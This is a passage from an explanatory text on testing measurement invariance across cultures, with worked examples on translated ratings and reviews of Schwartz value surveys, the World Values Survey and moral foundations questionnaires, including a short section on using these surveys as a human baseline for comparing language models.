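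Personas can still be useful in a pilot study, for example to find scenarios that people might disagree about. They are least reliable for the people online panels miss, so they cannot replace the raters missing from a narrow pool.

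## Running the invariance tests

Once they have the answers, researchers can write an equation that links them to the latent variable and check whether the same equation works in every group. For ratings on a numerical scale, the usual equation is the factor model:

y<sub>ijg</sub> = ν<sub>jg</sub> + λ<sub>jg</sub> η<sub>ig</sub> + ε<sub>ijg</sub>

Here y is the answer that person i in group g gives to item j, and η (eta) is that person's level on the latent variable. The intercept ν (nu) and the loading λ (lambda) describe the item, and the error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the answer. The subscript g on ν and λ means that they can differ between groups. Metric invariance requires λ to be equal across groups, and scalar invariance requires both λ and ν to be equal.

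Errors average out over a large group, so

mean answer to item j in group g = ν<sub>jg</sub> + λ<sub>jg</sub> α<sub>g</sub>

where α (alpha) is the group's average on the latent variable. Researchers observe only the left side, so a high mean may reflect a high α or a high ν.

The model also assumes that the latent variable causes the answers. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, note that invariance tests are of limited use when the items instead make up the construct. For example, a count of good deeds may include giving blood and visiting relatives, but people who do one do not necessarily do the other.

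### Testing one level at a time

The standard method is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers fit a series of factor models, each holding more parameters equal across groups than the one before, and check how much the fit worsens at each step.

Suppose 300 English speakers and 300 speakers of a second language rate three stories from 1 ("not a betrayal at all") to 6 ("a terrible betrayal"). In the stories, a man reports his brother, an employee sells a firm's plans, and a player joins the opposing team. The two groups care equally about loyalty, all the loadings are 1, and English speakers rate each story 4.0 on average. But the translator chose a harsh verb for "reports", which raises the intercept of the brothers' story by 0.6 in the second language.

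The second group's averages are therefore 4.6, 4.0 and 4.0. Its mean across the three stories is 4.2, compared with 4.0 for the English speakers. If people's average scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, this is a false effect of 0.25 standard deviations. An ordinary t-test would give a p-value of about 0.002, and a researcher who stopped there would report that speakers of the second language care more about loyalty.

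The first step is to find a model that fits each group separately (Byrne and van de Vijver, 2017, *The maximum likelihood alignment approach to testing for approximate measurement invariance*). In this example, this step cannot reveal a poor fit. Three items have six variances and covariances, and a one-factor model has six free parameters, so it fits any data. To test the fit, researchers need at least four items for a single factor, or several factors in the same model.

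They then fit the configural model, which has the same structure in all groups but no equal parameters. It also fits here.

The metric model constrains the loadings to be equal across groups. It fits as well as the previous model because the harsh verb raised everyone's rating by the same amount, which did not change how the ratings vary together.

The scalar model makes the intercepts equal and lets the latent means differ. Since the loadings are equal, a difference in latent means would shift the scores on all three stories by the same amount. The model's best fit is a gap of 0.2 on each story, but the actual gaps are 0.6, 0 and 0. Suppose the latent variance is 0.5 and each item's error variance is 0.42, which together give the standard deviation of 0.8. The chi-square statistic, which measures misfit, then rises by about 80, and any rise above 6 would be significant at the 5% level. The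 scalar test therefore detects the bad translation, which the two earlier tests miss.

### How much misfit to accept

A significance test is a poor guide in large samples, where trivial differences become significant. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found with simulated data that other fit indices depend much less on sample size and respond more to a lack of invariance. Researchers mostly use three:

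- CFI (comparative fit index) compares the model's misfit with that of a model in which the items are unrelated. A perfect fit is 1.
- RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) is roughly the misfit per degree of freedom. A perfect fit is 0.
- SRMR (standardized root mean square residual) is the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicts. A perfect fit is again 0.

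*Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance* (Sokolov, 2019) summarises the usual rules: CFI should be above 0.95, RMSEA below 0.05 and SRMR below 0.08. Many researchers tolerate a CFI of 0.90 or an RMSEA of 0.08.

These rules apply to one model at a time. To compare each model with the previous one, most researchers use limits that Chen (2007) derived from two simulation studies. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* gives the limits for groups of more than 300 people. The loadings differ if CFI falls by more than 0.01 and either RMSEA rises by more than 0.015 or SRMR rises by more than 0.03. The table adds limits that Leslie Rutkowski and Dubravka Svetina proposed for 10 to 20 groups. Weighted least squares is an estimation method for ordered answers.

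| Groups and estimation method | Parameters made equal | Largest fall in CFI | Largest rise in RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, maximum likelihood | Loadings | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 2, maximum likelihood | Intercepts | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 10–20, maximum likelihood | Loadings | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10–20, weighted least squares | Loadings | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 10–20, weighted least squares | Thresholds | 0.004 | 0.01 |

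In the example of the three stories, CFI falls from 1.00 to about 0.84 at the scalar step, far beyond any of these limits. An intercept shift of about 0.15 would lower CFI by 0.01 and produce a false effect of 0.06 standard deviations, so Chen's limit allows only a small error here. With other loadings or more items, the same fall in CFI could correspond to a larger or smaller error, so the calculation is worth redoing for each questionnaire.

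Chen also found that the indices change less when the groups differ in size. A faulty item is therefore easier to miss in a study with 2,000 English speakers and 200 speakers of another language than in one with 1,100 of each.

With many groups, the limits become much less certain. Sokolov simulated surveys with 10, 30 and 50 groups and four items on a four-point scale. In some simulations, two items had something in common besides the latent variable, as two stories about brothers might, and the fitted model did not account for it. RMSEA and TLI, a relative of CFI, then often wrongly suggested that adding constraints had improved the fit. In one set of simulations with 30 groups and complete invariance, TLI rose from 0.938 for the configural model to 0.976 for the scalar one. CFI was more dependable, but no limit worked in every condition. Sokolov advises simulating data that resemble one's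 own, with and without invariance, to see how far each index moves.

Sometimes the analysis has to stop at the configural model. Byrne and van de Vijver had data on family values from 5,482 students in 27 countries. Finding a separate model for each country was impractical, so they gave all the countries the same structure. The configural model had a CFI of only 0.837, so they could not go on to test loadings or intercepts.

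### Why some items have to be trusted

Now suppose the translator got the verb right but chose a milder word for "betrayal" in the question that follows every story. Raters in the second language apply the milder word more readily, so all three intercepts rise by 0.6 and all three averages are 4.6. Every test passes, and the scalar model fits perfectly with a latent mean 0.6 higher in the second group. The false effect is now 0.75 standard deviations, three times what it was before.

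The algebra shows why. Add any constant c to the standing of everyone in one group and subtract λ<sub>j</sub>c from each of that group's intercepts:

(ν<sub>j</sub> − λ<sub>j</sub>c) + λ<sub>j</sub>(η + c) = ν<sub>j</sub> + λ<sub>j</sub>η

*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) concludes that if every item might work differently across groups, no amount of data can separate differences in the items from a difference in the latent variable, because both can predict the same answers. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the items. The simplest assumption is that at least one item, called an anchor, works the same way in both groups.

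A biased anchor item can make unbiased items look biased. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five yes/no items. The log-odds of a yes are higher in the second group by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 than among people in the first group with the same level of the trait. If researchers choose the fifth item as their anchor, they assume its difference is zero. The other differences then become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2, and the second group's estimated latent mean rises by 0.8. The three unbiased items now look biased, and this model fits exactly as well as the correct one.

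The best evidence for an anchor comes from outside the test. Items with concrete wording that translators agreed on are better candidates than items they argued about. The bilingual trial described earlier provides stronger evidence because researchers can compare all the intercepts directly, even if all of them have shifted. It would reveal the milder word for "betrayal", but not a habit of choosing high numbers that is common among people who speak only the second language.

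### When exact equality fails

Full scalar invariance is rare in cross-cultural data. When it doesn't hold, researchers often use one of three methods that replace exact equality of all the items with a weaker assumption.

The oldest approach is partial invariance, in which researchers free the parameters that differ and keep the rest equal. Software estimates how much the fit would improve if each constraint were dropped. In the example with the harsh verb, freeing the intercept of the brothers' story removes all the misfit, while freeing one of the other intercepts leaves about three quarters of it. With the right intercept free, the estimated latent means are equal, as they should be.

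Usually, at least two items must keep equal loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues report that some studies found this insufficient, but that detailed simulations from 2019 found it adequate under various conditions. If a value has only two items, both must meet the rule, and Cieciuch and colleagues point out that longer questionnaires make it easier to find two that do.

Two matching items may still both be wrong. If the stories about the employee and the player had become milder by the same amount in translation, while the brothers' story was translated accurately, the ratings would show the same pattern and the researchers would free the wrong intercept. Searching the data for items to free also makes the results look more certain than they are. Wallin and Huang warn that ordinary confidence intervals are generally not valid at their stated level because they ignore the search.

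Approximate Bayesian invariance lets every parameter differ slightly between groups. Researchers specify in advance (in a "prior") that these differences follow a normal distribution around zero with a small variance, usually 0.01 or 0.05. A variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of the differences should lie within ±0.2. For a variance of 0.05, the range is about ±0.44. These ranges are in the units of the parameters, so the same variance is a tighter constraint on a hundred-point scale than on a five-point one.

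This method works well for a survey with many groups and many small differences that cancel out. It works poorly when there is one large difference, because the prior pulls the deviating item towards the others and makes the invariant items appear to deviate too. In the example, the estimated difference in latent means is 0.2, which is as wrong as the difference between the raw means, and the intercepts appear to differ by 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2. With a prior variance of 0.01, a difference of 0.4 is four standard deviations from zero, and a model check should flag it. With a variance of 0.05, it is less than two standard deviations from zero, and the model may well pass.

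Leitgöb and colleagues recommend trying several variances for the prior and preferring the smallest one that still fits. They also mention work showing that models that appear to fit well can still affect the ranking of countries, so researchers should check how the ranking changes with the prior.

The alignment method starts from the configural model and leaves its fit unchanged. It then chooses the latent means and variances that make the items look as invariant as possible. To do so it minimises a total in which each difference between groups counts roughly as its square root, the form that Padgett (2026) gives in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*. Square roots favour one large difference over several small ones. For the three stories:

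| Assumed difference in latent means | Remaining differences in intercepts | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.4, −0.2, −0.2 | 1.53 |
| 0.6 | 0, −0.6, −0.6 | 1.55 |

The total is smallest at zero, which is correct, but it would have been smallest at 0.6 if two of the three stories had shifted. Alignment works when the true pattern is also the simplest one. Leitgöb and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that alignment should be reliable if fewer than 20% of the parameters differ, although it has also worked in simulations where half did.

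*Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), which proposes a rival method for ranking countries, argues that alignment needs more invariance than it seems to, because it compares groups in pairs. If an item has shifted in three of ten countries, each of those three differs from each of the other seven, so at least 21 of the 45 pairs differ.

The next table compares the methods when one, two or all three stories shift by 0.6. The groups care equally about loyalty in every case, so the correct difference is 0.

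| Method | One story shifts | Two shift | All three shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing raw means | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Exact scalar model | 0.2, model rejected | 0.4, model rejected | 0.6, model accepted |
| Partial invariance | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Approximate Bayesian | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Partial invariance and alignment fully correct the error when most items are sound, but when most are not, they leave a larger error than the raw means have. Neither method is a safe default for a short scale, where two badly translated items can be a majority.

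Researchers often turn to alignment because other models have failed. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), for example, a 12-item scale failed the scalar test, and the partial model did not converge. The researchers then used alignment and accepted a result only if it accounted for enough of the variation in item parameters and a small enough proportion of the parameters still differed.

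Byrne and van de Vijver also applied alignment to their 27 countries. The exact tests had indicated 108 misspecified parameters, but the amount of non-invariance under alignment was acceptable, and they judged the country means trustworthy. That judgment is generous, because alignment keeps the fit of the configural model and so does not correct a model that describes the answers poorly.

With at least 30 to 50 groups, researchers can instead use a multilevel model, which lets intercepts and loadings vary randomly across groups. They can then test whether a country characteristic, such as average education, explains why an item works differently across countries.

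### Yes/no and ordered answers

Yes/no answers follow the log-odds equation used earlier for the two Chinese versions of the brothers' story. Researchers who work with such items usually call a difference in threshold or loading between groups differential item functioning (DIF). DIF is uniform if only the threshold differs, so that one group is readier to say yes at every level of concern for loyalty. It is non-uniform if the loading differs, so that the gap between groups depends on how much people care about loyalty.

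Logistic regression is the easiest way to look for both:

log-odds of yes = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> × score + b<sub>2</sub> × group + b<sub>3</sub> × score × group

The score is the number of other stories that the person called a betrayal, and group is 0 or 1. If b<sub>3</sub> is zero, b<sub>2</sub> measures uniform DIF; a nonzero b<sub>3</sub> indicates non-uniform DIF. Suppose there are ten stories, and we look only at people who said yes to six of the nine besides the brothers' story. If 70% of the English speakers among them also say yes to the brothers' story, compared with 50% of the others, the log-odds differ by 0.85. Since both groups seem equally ready to see betrayal elsewhere, the gap suggests a difference specific to this story. The Mantel–Haenszel method makes the same comparison at each score and pools the results, which works well for uniform DIF but can miss non-uniform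 DIF.

These methods use the score as the anchor. If several of the other stories also have DIF, people with the same score don't care about loyalty equally. Researchers often remove the flagged stories from the score and repeat the analysis, but this helps only if the remaining stories are free of DIF. A score based on nine answers is also noisy. If one group cares more about loyalty on average, its members with a score of six will tend to care more than the other group's members with the same score, so an item without DIF may look biased.

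Item response theory avoids this second problem by estimating the latent variable within the model. Researchers still need anchors, but they fit the model twice, once with the suspect item's loading and threshold equal across groups and once with both free, and test whether the free version fits significantly better. The MIMIC model instead puts all the groups into one factor model and uses group membership to predict both the latent variable and the answer to the suspect item. It needs fewer people, but its standard form assumes equal loadings and so cannot detect non-uniform DIF.

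Ordered answers on a six-point scale have five thresholds, and a rater chooses 4 if their reaction lies between the third and the fourth. Scalar invariance requires each threshold to be the same across languages. A mistranslated story will probably move all five together, while a mistranslated answer scale may move only one. If the label for 6 is "terrible" in English and "unforgivable" in the other language, only the top threshold rises. In a model with a single intercept per item, this would appear only as a slightly lower average, with no sign that one label caused it.

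Threshold models are harder to fit. When Sokolov used weighted least squares, the configural model failed to reach a solution for some simulated datasets in 40 of 81 conditions, often because nobody in some group had chosen a particular answer. Researchers can merge rare answers with adjacent ones, provided they do so in every group.

Some value datasets have only one rating per value, so there is no other item to compare it with. Padgett proposes a model that estimates each country's average and spread on the item and penalises differences between countries. In a trial on a happiness question, Indonesia's answers were unusually high. Padgett acknowledges that Indonesians may be happier or may tend to give higher answers to such questions, and that it is impossible to tell which from one item. A project meant to compare cultures should therefore include several items for each value from the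 start.

### Sample sizes, software and reporting

Chen's limits are for groups of more than 300 people. Studies often have fewer, and Cieciuch and colleagues had 201 to 547 in each of eight countries. Smaller faults take larger samples to detect. In the example of the three stories, a chi-square test would have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.6 shift with about 40 people per language, but would need about 540 per language for the same chance of detecting a shift of 0.15. A small study that passes the scalar test has therefore ruled out only large faults.

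Mplus, a commercial program, runs all the factor models described here, including the Bayesian and alignment versions. Among the free packages for R, lavaan runs the exact tests, sirt does alignment, and simsem generates data for simulations like Sokolov's. Any general statistics program can run the logistic regression.

Most psychologists skip the tests. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues searched 426 articles with open data for *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) and found 929 comparisons of scale means in 96 of them. The original researchers had tested invariance for only 4% of these comparisons, and Maassen and colleagues could not reproduce any of the reported tests. They then ran 174 new tests where the data gave enough statistical power. Only 26% reached scalar invariance, and 58% failed completely. Many of these comparisons were between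 experimental groups or points in time, where one would expect fewer problems than between languages. Cross-cultural psychologists test somewhat more often, but Byrne and van de Vijver cite a review in which only 17% of studies in the field's main journal included a test.

To make a test reproducible, researchers should publish the data and code, the number of people in each group, the estimation method, and the fit of every model they tried, including those that failed. They should name the anchors and the parameters they freed, explain why they chose them, and give the prior variance if they used one. They should also report how much the comparison between groups depends on these choices. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) does this by estimating a model with full scalar invariance alongside the partial one, so readers can see what the correction changed.

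For each item with DIF, a difference in probability is easier to interpret than a difference in log-odds. A translator can act on a finding like "At the same level of concern for loyalty, speakers of the second language are 20 percentage points less likely to call this a betrayal." Wallin and Huang recommend averaging such differences over the same range of standings for all groups, since the gap usually varies across that range.

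The statistics show which item differs, but researchers usually have to ask people why. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues describe a survey question about how proud people were of their country's social security system, which failed an invariance test. When a researcher asked respondents in different countries what they had been thinking of, their answers showed that they understood "social security system" differently.

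## What the tests show for Schwartz value surveys

For almost two decades, researchers have tried to get comparable country averages from the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They have lengthened it, simplified its wording and relaxed the test for measurement invariance. The questionnaire now works well for comparing how values relate to one another, but its averages are comparable only within some small sets of countries.

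### Seven values from 21 items

The European Social Survey uses a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire, with two items for each of his ten original values and a third for universalism. In *Bringing Values Back In*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) analysed the answers of 39,596 people in 20 countries from the survey's first round. In every country, at least two pairs of values correlated so strongly that a factor model could not separate them. Nearly all these pairs were neighbours on Schwartz's circle, which fits his theory, but the overlap meant that the questionnaire did not measure ten distinct values. Davidov and colleagues merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven. In *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz’ Human Values Scale?*, Knoppen and Saris (2009) questioned whether such mergers are meaningful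 and proposed a different approach.

The seven-value model fitted about as well with equal loadings as without them (CFI was 0.91 in both cases). With equal intercepts, CFI fell to 0.82, and Davidov and colleagues rejected the model. RMSEA was still only 0.02, so a researcher using that index alone would have accepted it. The survey's next two rounds also supported equal loadings (metric invariance) but not equal intercepts (scalar invariance).

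The model fit some pairs of countries better. For Denmark and Spain, the fit became acceptable once five intercepts were free to differ. Spaniards gave more importance to security (by 0.91 points on the six-point scale) and to power and achievement (0.42), while Danes gave more to hedonism (0.40). Spaniards also scored 0.10 higher on conformity and tradition, but two of that value's four items had free intercepts, so this small difference depends on the other two.

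Researchers cannot combine such pairs into a ranking, because two groups that are each comparable with a third may not be fully comparable with each other. Danes were comparable with both Spaniards and Belgians on all seven values, but Belgians and Spaniards were comparable on only five.

### More items and simpler sentences

Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, gave the 40-item version to 602 students in Poland and 602 in Germany. Nine of the ten values reached partial scalar invariance, although conformity and tradition again had to share a factor. Only seven values reached it when they used just the 21 items closest to those in the European Social Survey.

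Partial invariance usually requires two items per value that work the same way in both countries. The longer version has three hedonism items, and the one about having fun worked differently in the two countries, which left two. The shorter version has two hedonism items, and one of them failed, which left only one.

This is an advantage, but extra items also make the test easier to pass. Suppose every item has a 30% chance of working differently in two countries. The chance that at least two items work the same way in both is then 49% for a value with two items, 78% with three and 92% with four, even though the items are no better.

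Cieciuch and colleagues describe two further changes in the 57-item version, which has three items per value. Each item is now a single sentence, because people may agree with only one half of a two-sentence item. Every item also describes something as important to the person, whereas earlier versions sometimes mentioned wishes or feelings. For example, a two-sentence item about having new ideas and liking to do things in one's own way became "Being creative is important to him".

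*The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale*, by Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), tested an early form of this version in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. It reports scalar invariance across nearly all the countries for 10 of the 19 values. This is much better than the result for the 21-item version, but the changes were made together, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. Eight mostly European convenience samples may also be easier to compare than representative samples from 20 countries.

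In Cieciuch and colleagues' detailed results, only five values reached full or partial scalar invariance in all eight countries: both kinds of self-direction, stimulation, societal security and caring. Seven values did not reach it in any country: achievement, face, tradition, humility, dependability and both kinds of conformity. A shortage of items cannot fully explain these failures, because achievement, tradition and interpersonal conformity each had three. The failures are also inconvenient, because tradition and conformity are among the values people most often have in mind when they contrast cultures.

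Cieciuch and colleagues then applied the approximate Bayesian test to the same answers, and all 19 values passed. The improvement came entirely from the test's more lenient standard.

Some of the passes were also narrow. Stimulation, achievement and humility passed only after Cieciuch and colleagues doubled the allowed variance from 0.01 to 0.02. Stimulation had passed the exact test in full, so the approximate test is not always more lenient. Tradition had a posterior predictive p-value of 0.028. Values near 0.5 indicate an excellent fit, and values near zero indicate a poor one. The researchers accepted this fit, but it would have failed the stricter cut-off of 0.05 that some others use.

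### Forty-nine cultural groups

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) reports the largest test of the 57-item version, with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups answering in 32 languages. The test combines data that other researchers collected between 2017 and 2020, mostly from convenience samples. The groups' average age ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to almost 46 in South Africa.

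The first check was for reliability, using Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who rate one item for a value highly also tend to rate its other items highly. For 15 of the 19 values, alpha exceeded 0.60, a modest standard for three items, in at least 41 groups. It exceeded 0.60 in only four groups for humility, 16 for personal security, 27 for achievement and 35 for independence of thought.

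Schwartz and Cieciuch found good support for the circle using multidimensional scaling, which places strongly correlated values close together on a map. In the pooled data, all 19 values appeared in the predicted order. The maps for all 49 groups matched the pooled map on the first dimension, and 40 matched it on the second. The maps for Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly differed from it on the second dimension.

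The invariance tests used a separate model for each of four broader groups of the 19 values. The table gives the CFI at each level of invariance.

| Broader value | Same structure | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence, humility) | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism) | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
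| Conservation (security, conformity, tradition, face) | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement (achievement, power), adjusted model | 0.963 | 0.942 | 0.820 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch concluded that the first three reached metric invariance. Self-enhancement came close, but only after they let the errors of two pairs of similar items correlate. None of the four reached scalar invariance. CFI fell by 0.07 to 0.12 at that step, far more than Chen's limit of 0.01. Cut-offs for so many groups are uncertain, but a somewhat looser limit would not change the result. They did not test for partial scalar invariance, so smaller sets of these groups may still be comparable on some values.

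The self-enhancement model fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs, and its fit generally improved with a country's level of human development (a correlation of 0.55 with CFI). Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who face scarcity distinguish less between different kinds of self-interest. Alternatively, the items may suit richer countries better. In either case, a separate score for achievement is less trustworthy where researchers have the least other data.

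Testing for approximate rather than exact invariance helps only partly with the European data. In *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018) examined 274,447 respondents from the 15 countries that took part in all of the first six rounds of the European Social Survey. Openness to change and self-enhancement were approximately invariant in almost every round, but self-transcendence and conservation were approximately invariant only across a subset of the countries.

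Averages can be hard to compare even within one country. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the 57 items to 9,590 people in China, aged 11 to 60. The comparison between men and women passed the scalar test for all four broader values, with CFI falling by no more than 0.002. The comparison across age groups passed the metric test but failed the scalar test, with CFI falling by 0.024 to 0.032.

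Wang and colleagues think China's rapid social change may be responsible. But schoolchildren filled in the questionnaire on paper in class, while adults answered online, so the setting may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, a Chinese average depends partly on the participants' ages, and about 70% of those whose age and sex are known were 20 or younger.

The Chinese circle had the same overall arrangement, but dependability lay between self-enhancement and conservation, away from caring. Both kinds of security also lay close to universalism. Wang and colleagues connect these differences with Confucian ideas of trust and with the view that personal safety depends on the safety of the group. They also contrast the first-place ranking of societal security in China with that of benevolence in other cultures. That comparison requires measurement invariance between China and those cultures,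 which the study did not test.

### Why a stable circle does not give a ranking

Schwartz's circle of values depends on correlations within each group, and adding the same amount to everyone's answers does not change a correlation. If a translator words the three items on personal security a little too mildly, and everyone in the country rates them 0.15 points higher as a result, the country's average for personal security rises but its circle stays the same.

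Even such a small shift could change how groups rank. For the middle half of the 49 groups, the average rating of personal security was 0.22 to 0.37 points above people's average rating of all values. An extra 0.15 points could therefore lift a group from the bottom quarter of the ranking to the top quarter. The same move would take about 0.6 points for tradition, on which the groups differ more.

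Schwartz and Cieciuch say that metric invariance also lets researchers compare value hierarchies, meaning how each group ranks the values by importance. This seems too generous, because the ranking also depends on the intercepts. Rule-following is typically 16th of the 19 values, but wording that raised its score by 0.3 would put it 12th. Only the top and bottom of the hierarchy are fairly safe. Caring is typically near the top, about two points above both kinds of power, and a translation would have to be very poor to reverse that.

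### Correcting for how people use the scale

Some people rate almost everything highly. To correct for this, researchers subtract each person's average across all items from each of their ratings, which they call centering. If Anna rates tradition 5 and her overall average is 4.8, her centered score is 0.2. If Ben rates it 4 and his average is 3.2, his score is 0.8, so tradition matters more to him, relative to his other values, than it does to Anna. Schwartz's reason for centering, quoted by Borg and Bardi, is that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values.

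Centering and invariance tests address different errors. In a scalar model, a national habit of choosing high numbers can look like a difference in values, but centering removes the effect of the habit. If one mistranslated tradition item gets ratings 0.6 points too high, the tradition score, an average of three items, rises by 0.2, while each person's average over 57 items rises by only 0.01. Centering therefore removes almost none of this error, but a scalar test can detect it. Neither method helps if all three tradition items shift together.

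The comparison of Denmark and Spain used uncentered answers, which can affect which country appears to score higher on a value. Spaniards scored higher both on power and achievement and on universalism and benevolence, which lie on opposite sides of the circle, as would be expected if they were more inclined to choose high ratings. Their average lead over the seven values was about 0.15 points. Subtracting this from each difference leaves Spain well ahead on security but turns its small leads on universalism and benevolence (0.12) and on conformity and tradition (0.10) into small deficits.

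Centering would also remove a real difference if people in one country cared more about all the values. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, notes that researchers disagree about what the common part of people's ratings represents. Some see it as a response style and others as a wish to give socially desirable answers. Rudnev's simulation showed that centering can make value scores more accurate.

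### The World Values Survey's emancipative values

Schwartz's questionnaires mostly fail at the last step, while the World Values Survey's index of emancipative values fails at the first. The political scientist Christian Welzel built this index from 12 questions on autonomy, equality, choice and voice, and uses it to explain differences in democracy. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations from the World Values Survey*, tried to fit one model to 98 countries, but the estimation did not converge. Their results for four of Welzel's ten "cultural zones" raised doubts about this index and a companion index of secular values.

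*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) extended the test to all ten zones and found that the index lacked even configural invariance. In five zones, the model could be estimated only without the question about protecting freedom of speech. The autonomy and voice questions ask people to choose priorities from a list, and ordinary factor analysis does not suit such answers, so their failure may partly reflect the method. But the equality questions, which use ordinary rating scales, also failed.

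Only "choice", which covers the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, formed a coherent scale everywhere. Its CFI fell from 1.00 to 0.56 when the loadings and intercepts were constrained to be equal across zones, but it passed an approximate test. Across countries, it passed in four of the survey's first six waves. The supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* traces most of the problems in the other two waves to several Muslim-majority countries, including Pakistan, Algeria and Jordan, where attitudes to homosexuality were often only weakly related to attitudes to divorce and abortion.

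Ignoring the problem changed the results, but not drastically. In waves three to six, correlations between the simple country averages for "choice" and the model's estimates ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2016) reject this kind of test altogether and would instead judge an index by its links with outside variables.

### Using these surveys as the human reference for AI

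These limits also apply when researchers compare a language model's answers with the surveys. The claim that a model's values are closer to Denmark's than to Spain's relies on averages, so researchers must first establish scalar invariance between Danes and Spaniards. They can run the partial test for the countries they want to compare, then check whether the result holds without the items that failed. The tests do not support ranking 20 or 49 countries by their distance from a model.

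Claims about one country at a time require less invariance. A researcher can test which of two models better predicts Spaniards' answers to the Spanish questionnaire, even if an item is badly worded in Spanish, because both models are predicting the same answers. A researcher can also test whether simulated respondents reproduce the relation between universalism and attitudes to immigration found among real respondents, and whether they do so equally well in several countries, since metric invariance is enough to compare such relations among real respondents across countries.

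An evaluation that uses the 21-item version should report the seven values that researchers can separate, because if a model appears to match a country on benevolence but not on universalism, the difference may only be noise. If the human scores are centered, the model's scores must be centered over the same set of items. Otherwise a model that gives high ratings to everything will look as if it shares the values of any country where respondents also tend to choose high numbers.

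## What the tests show for moral questionnaires and dilemmas

Moral questionnaires have mostly done worse than Schwartz's surveys in tests of measurement invariance. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire often fails at the first step, so it is doubtful that it measures the same five concerns in different countries. Its replacement does better. Many studies of moral dilemmas use only one or two dilemmas, which is too few for a factor model.

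### Five foundations in 27 countries

In 2012 the Survey of World Views collected answers from students in 33 countries, which together hold about two thirds of the world's population. It included a 20-item short form of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with four items per foundation. Researchers tested whether the five foundations appeared in each of the 27 countries with at least 100 participants.

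The researchers divided the countries into three sets of nine, each drawn from nearly every region of the world. If the original model failed in the first set, they would revise it and test the revision on the second set, then repeat the process with the third. This guards against accepting a model that fits only because they adjusted it to one set of data.

The original model failed in all nine countries in the first set, including the United States and Germany. In each country, the estimated correlation between at least two foundations was greater than 1, which is impossible. This usually means a model has more factors than researchers can distinguish in people's answers. The same problem led Davidov and colleagues to merge some of Schwartz's values.

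The researchers then pooled the data from the nine countries and looked for the five factors closest to the original ones. Only 10 of the 20 items were most strongly related to the foundation they were supposed to measure. An item on compassion, for instance, was more strongly related to fairness than to care.

The revised model let some items count towards several foundations. It ran in six of the nine countries in the second set. Its fit there was already poor when only the structure was the same across countries (CFI = 0.870), and CFI fell to 0.819 with equal loadings and 0.621 with equal intercepts. In the third set it ran in only two countries, and a modified version ran in three (Brazil, Ethiopia and Singapore). Neither version ran in England.

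The model also failed in the United States and England, so cultural difference cannot be the whole explanation. The participants were paid, whereas the questionnaire's developers had relied on volunteers who were curious about their own morals. The samples were fairly small, from 139 people in Mexico to 411 in Morocco. Everyone answered the items in the same order, which can make neighbouring answers more alike. But a questionnaire about general beliefs on how the world works did much better with the same participants. An international team had developed that questionnaire from the outset, while Western psychologists had written the moral foundations items.

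### Why another study found the five factors stable

*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) seems to contradict this result. It tested the short form in 30 societies and found the same five factors in WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, but the factor loadings differed between the two groups.

Atari and colleagues point out that this study treated WEIRD and non-WEIRD as a simple dichotomy. It is easier to find five factors in two large blocs than in every country. Larger samples make the estimates more stable, so fewer correlations exceed 1 by chance. Pooling countries can also make two foundations look distinct when they are not distinct within any single country.

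Suppose that in every country, concern for authority and concern for purity rise and fall together perfectly, and each has a variance of 1. All the countries have the same average for authority, but their averages for purity differ, with a variance of 0.5. In the pooled data, purity then has a variance of 1.5, and its correlation with authority is

1 / √(1 × 1.5) ≈ 0.82

A model with separate factors for authority and purity would run on the pooled data but fail in every individual country. In the 27-country test, the researchers avoided this problem by standardising the answers within each country before pooling them.

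Both findings can be correct, because people across a large bloc of countries may show five separate concerns even if 20 items cannot separate them among a few hundred students in Kenya or Germany. Neither study found equal loadings, so neither supports comparing countries' averages on the short form. In earlier work, Atari and colleagues compared Iran with the United States, and the questionnaire failed at every level of invariance.

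### The second Moral Foundations Questionnaire

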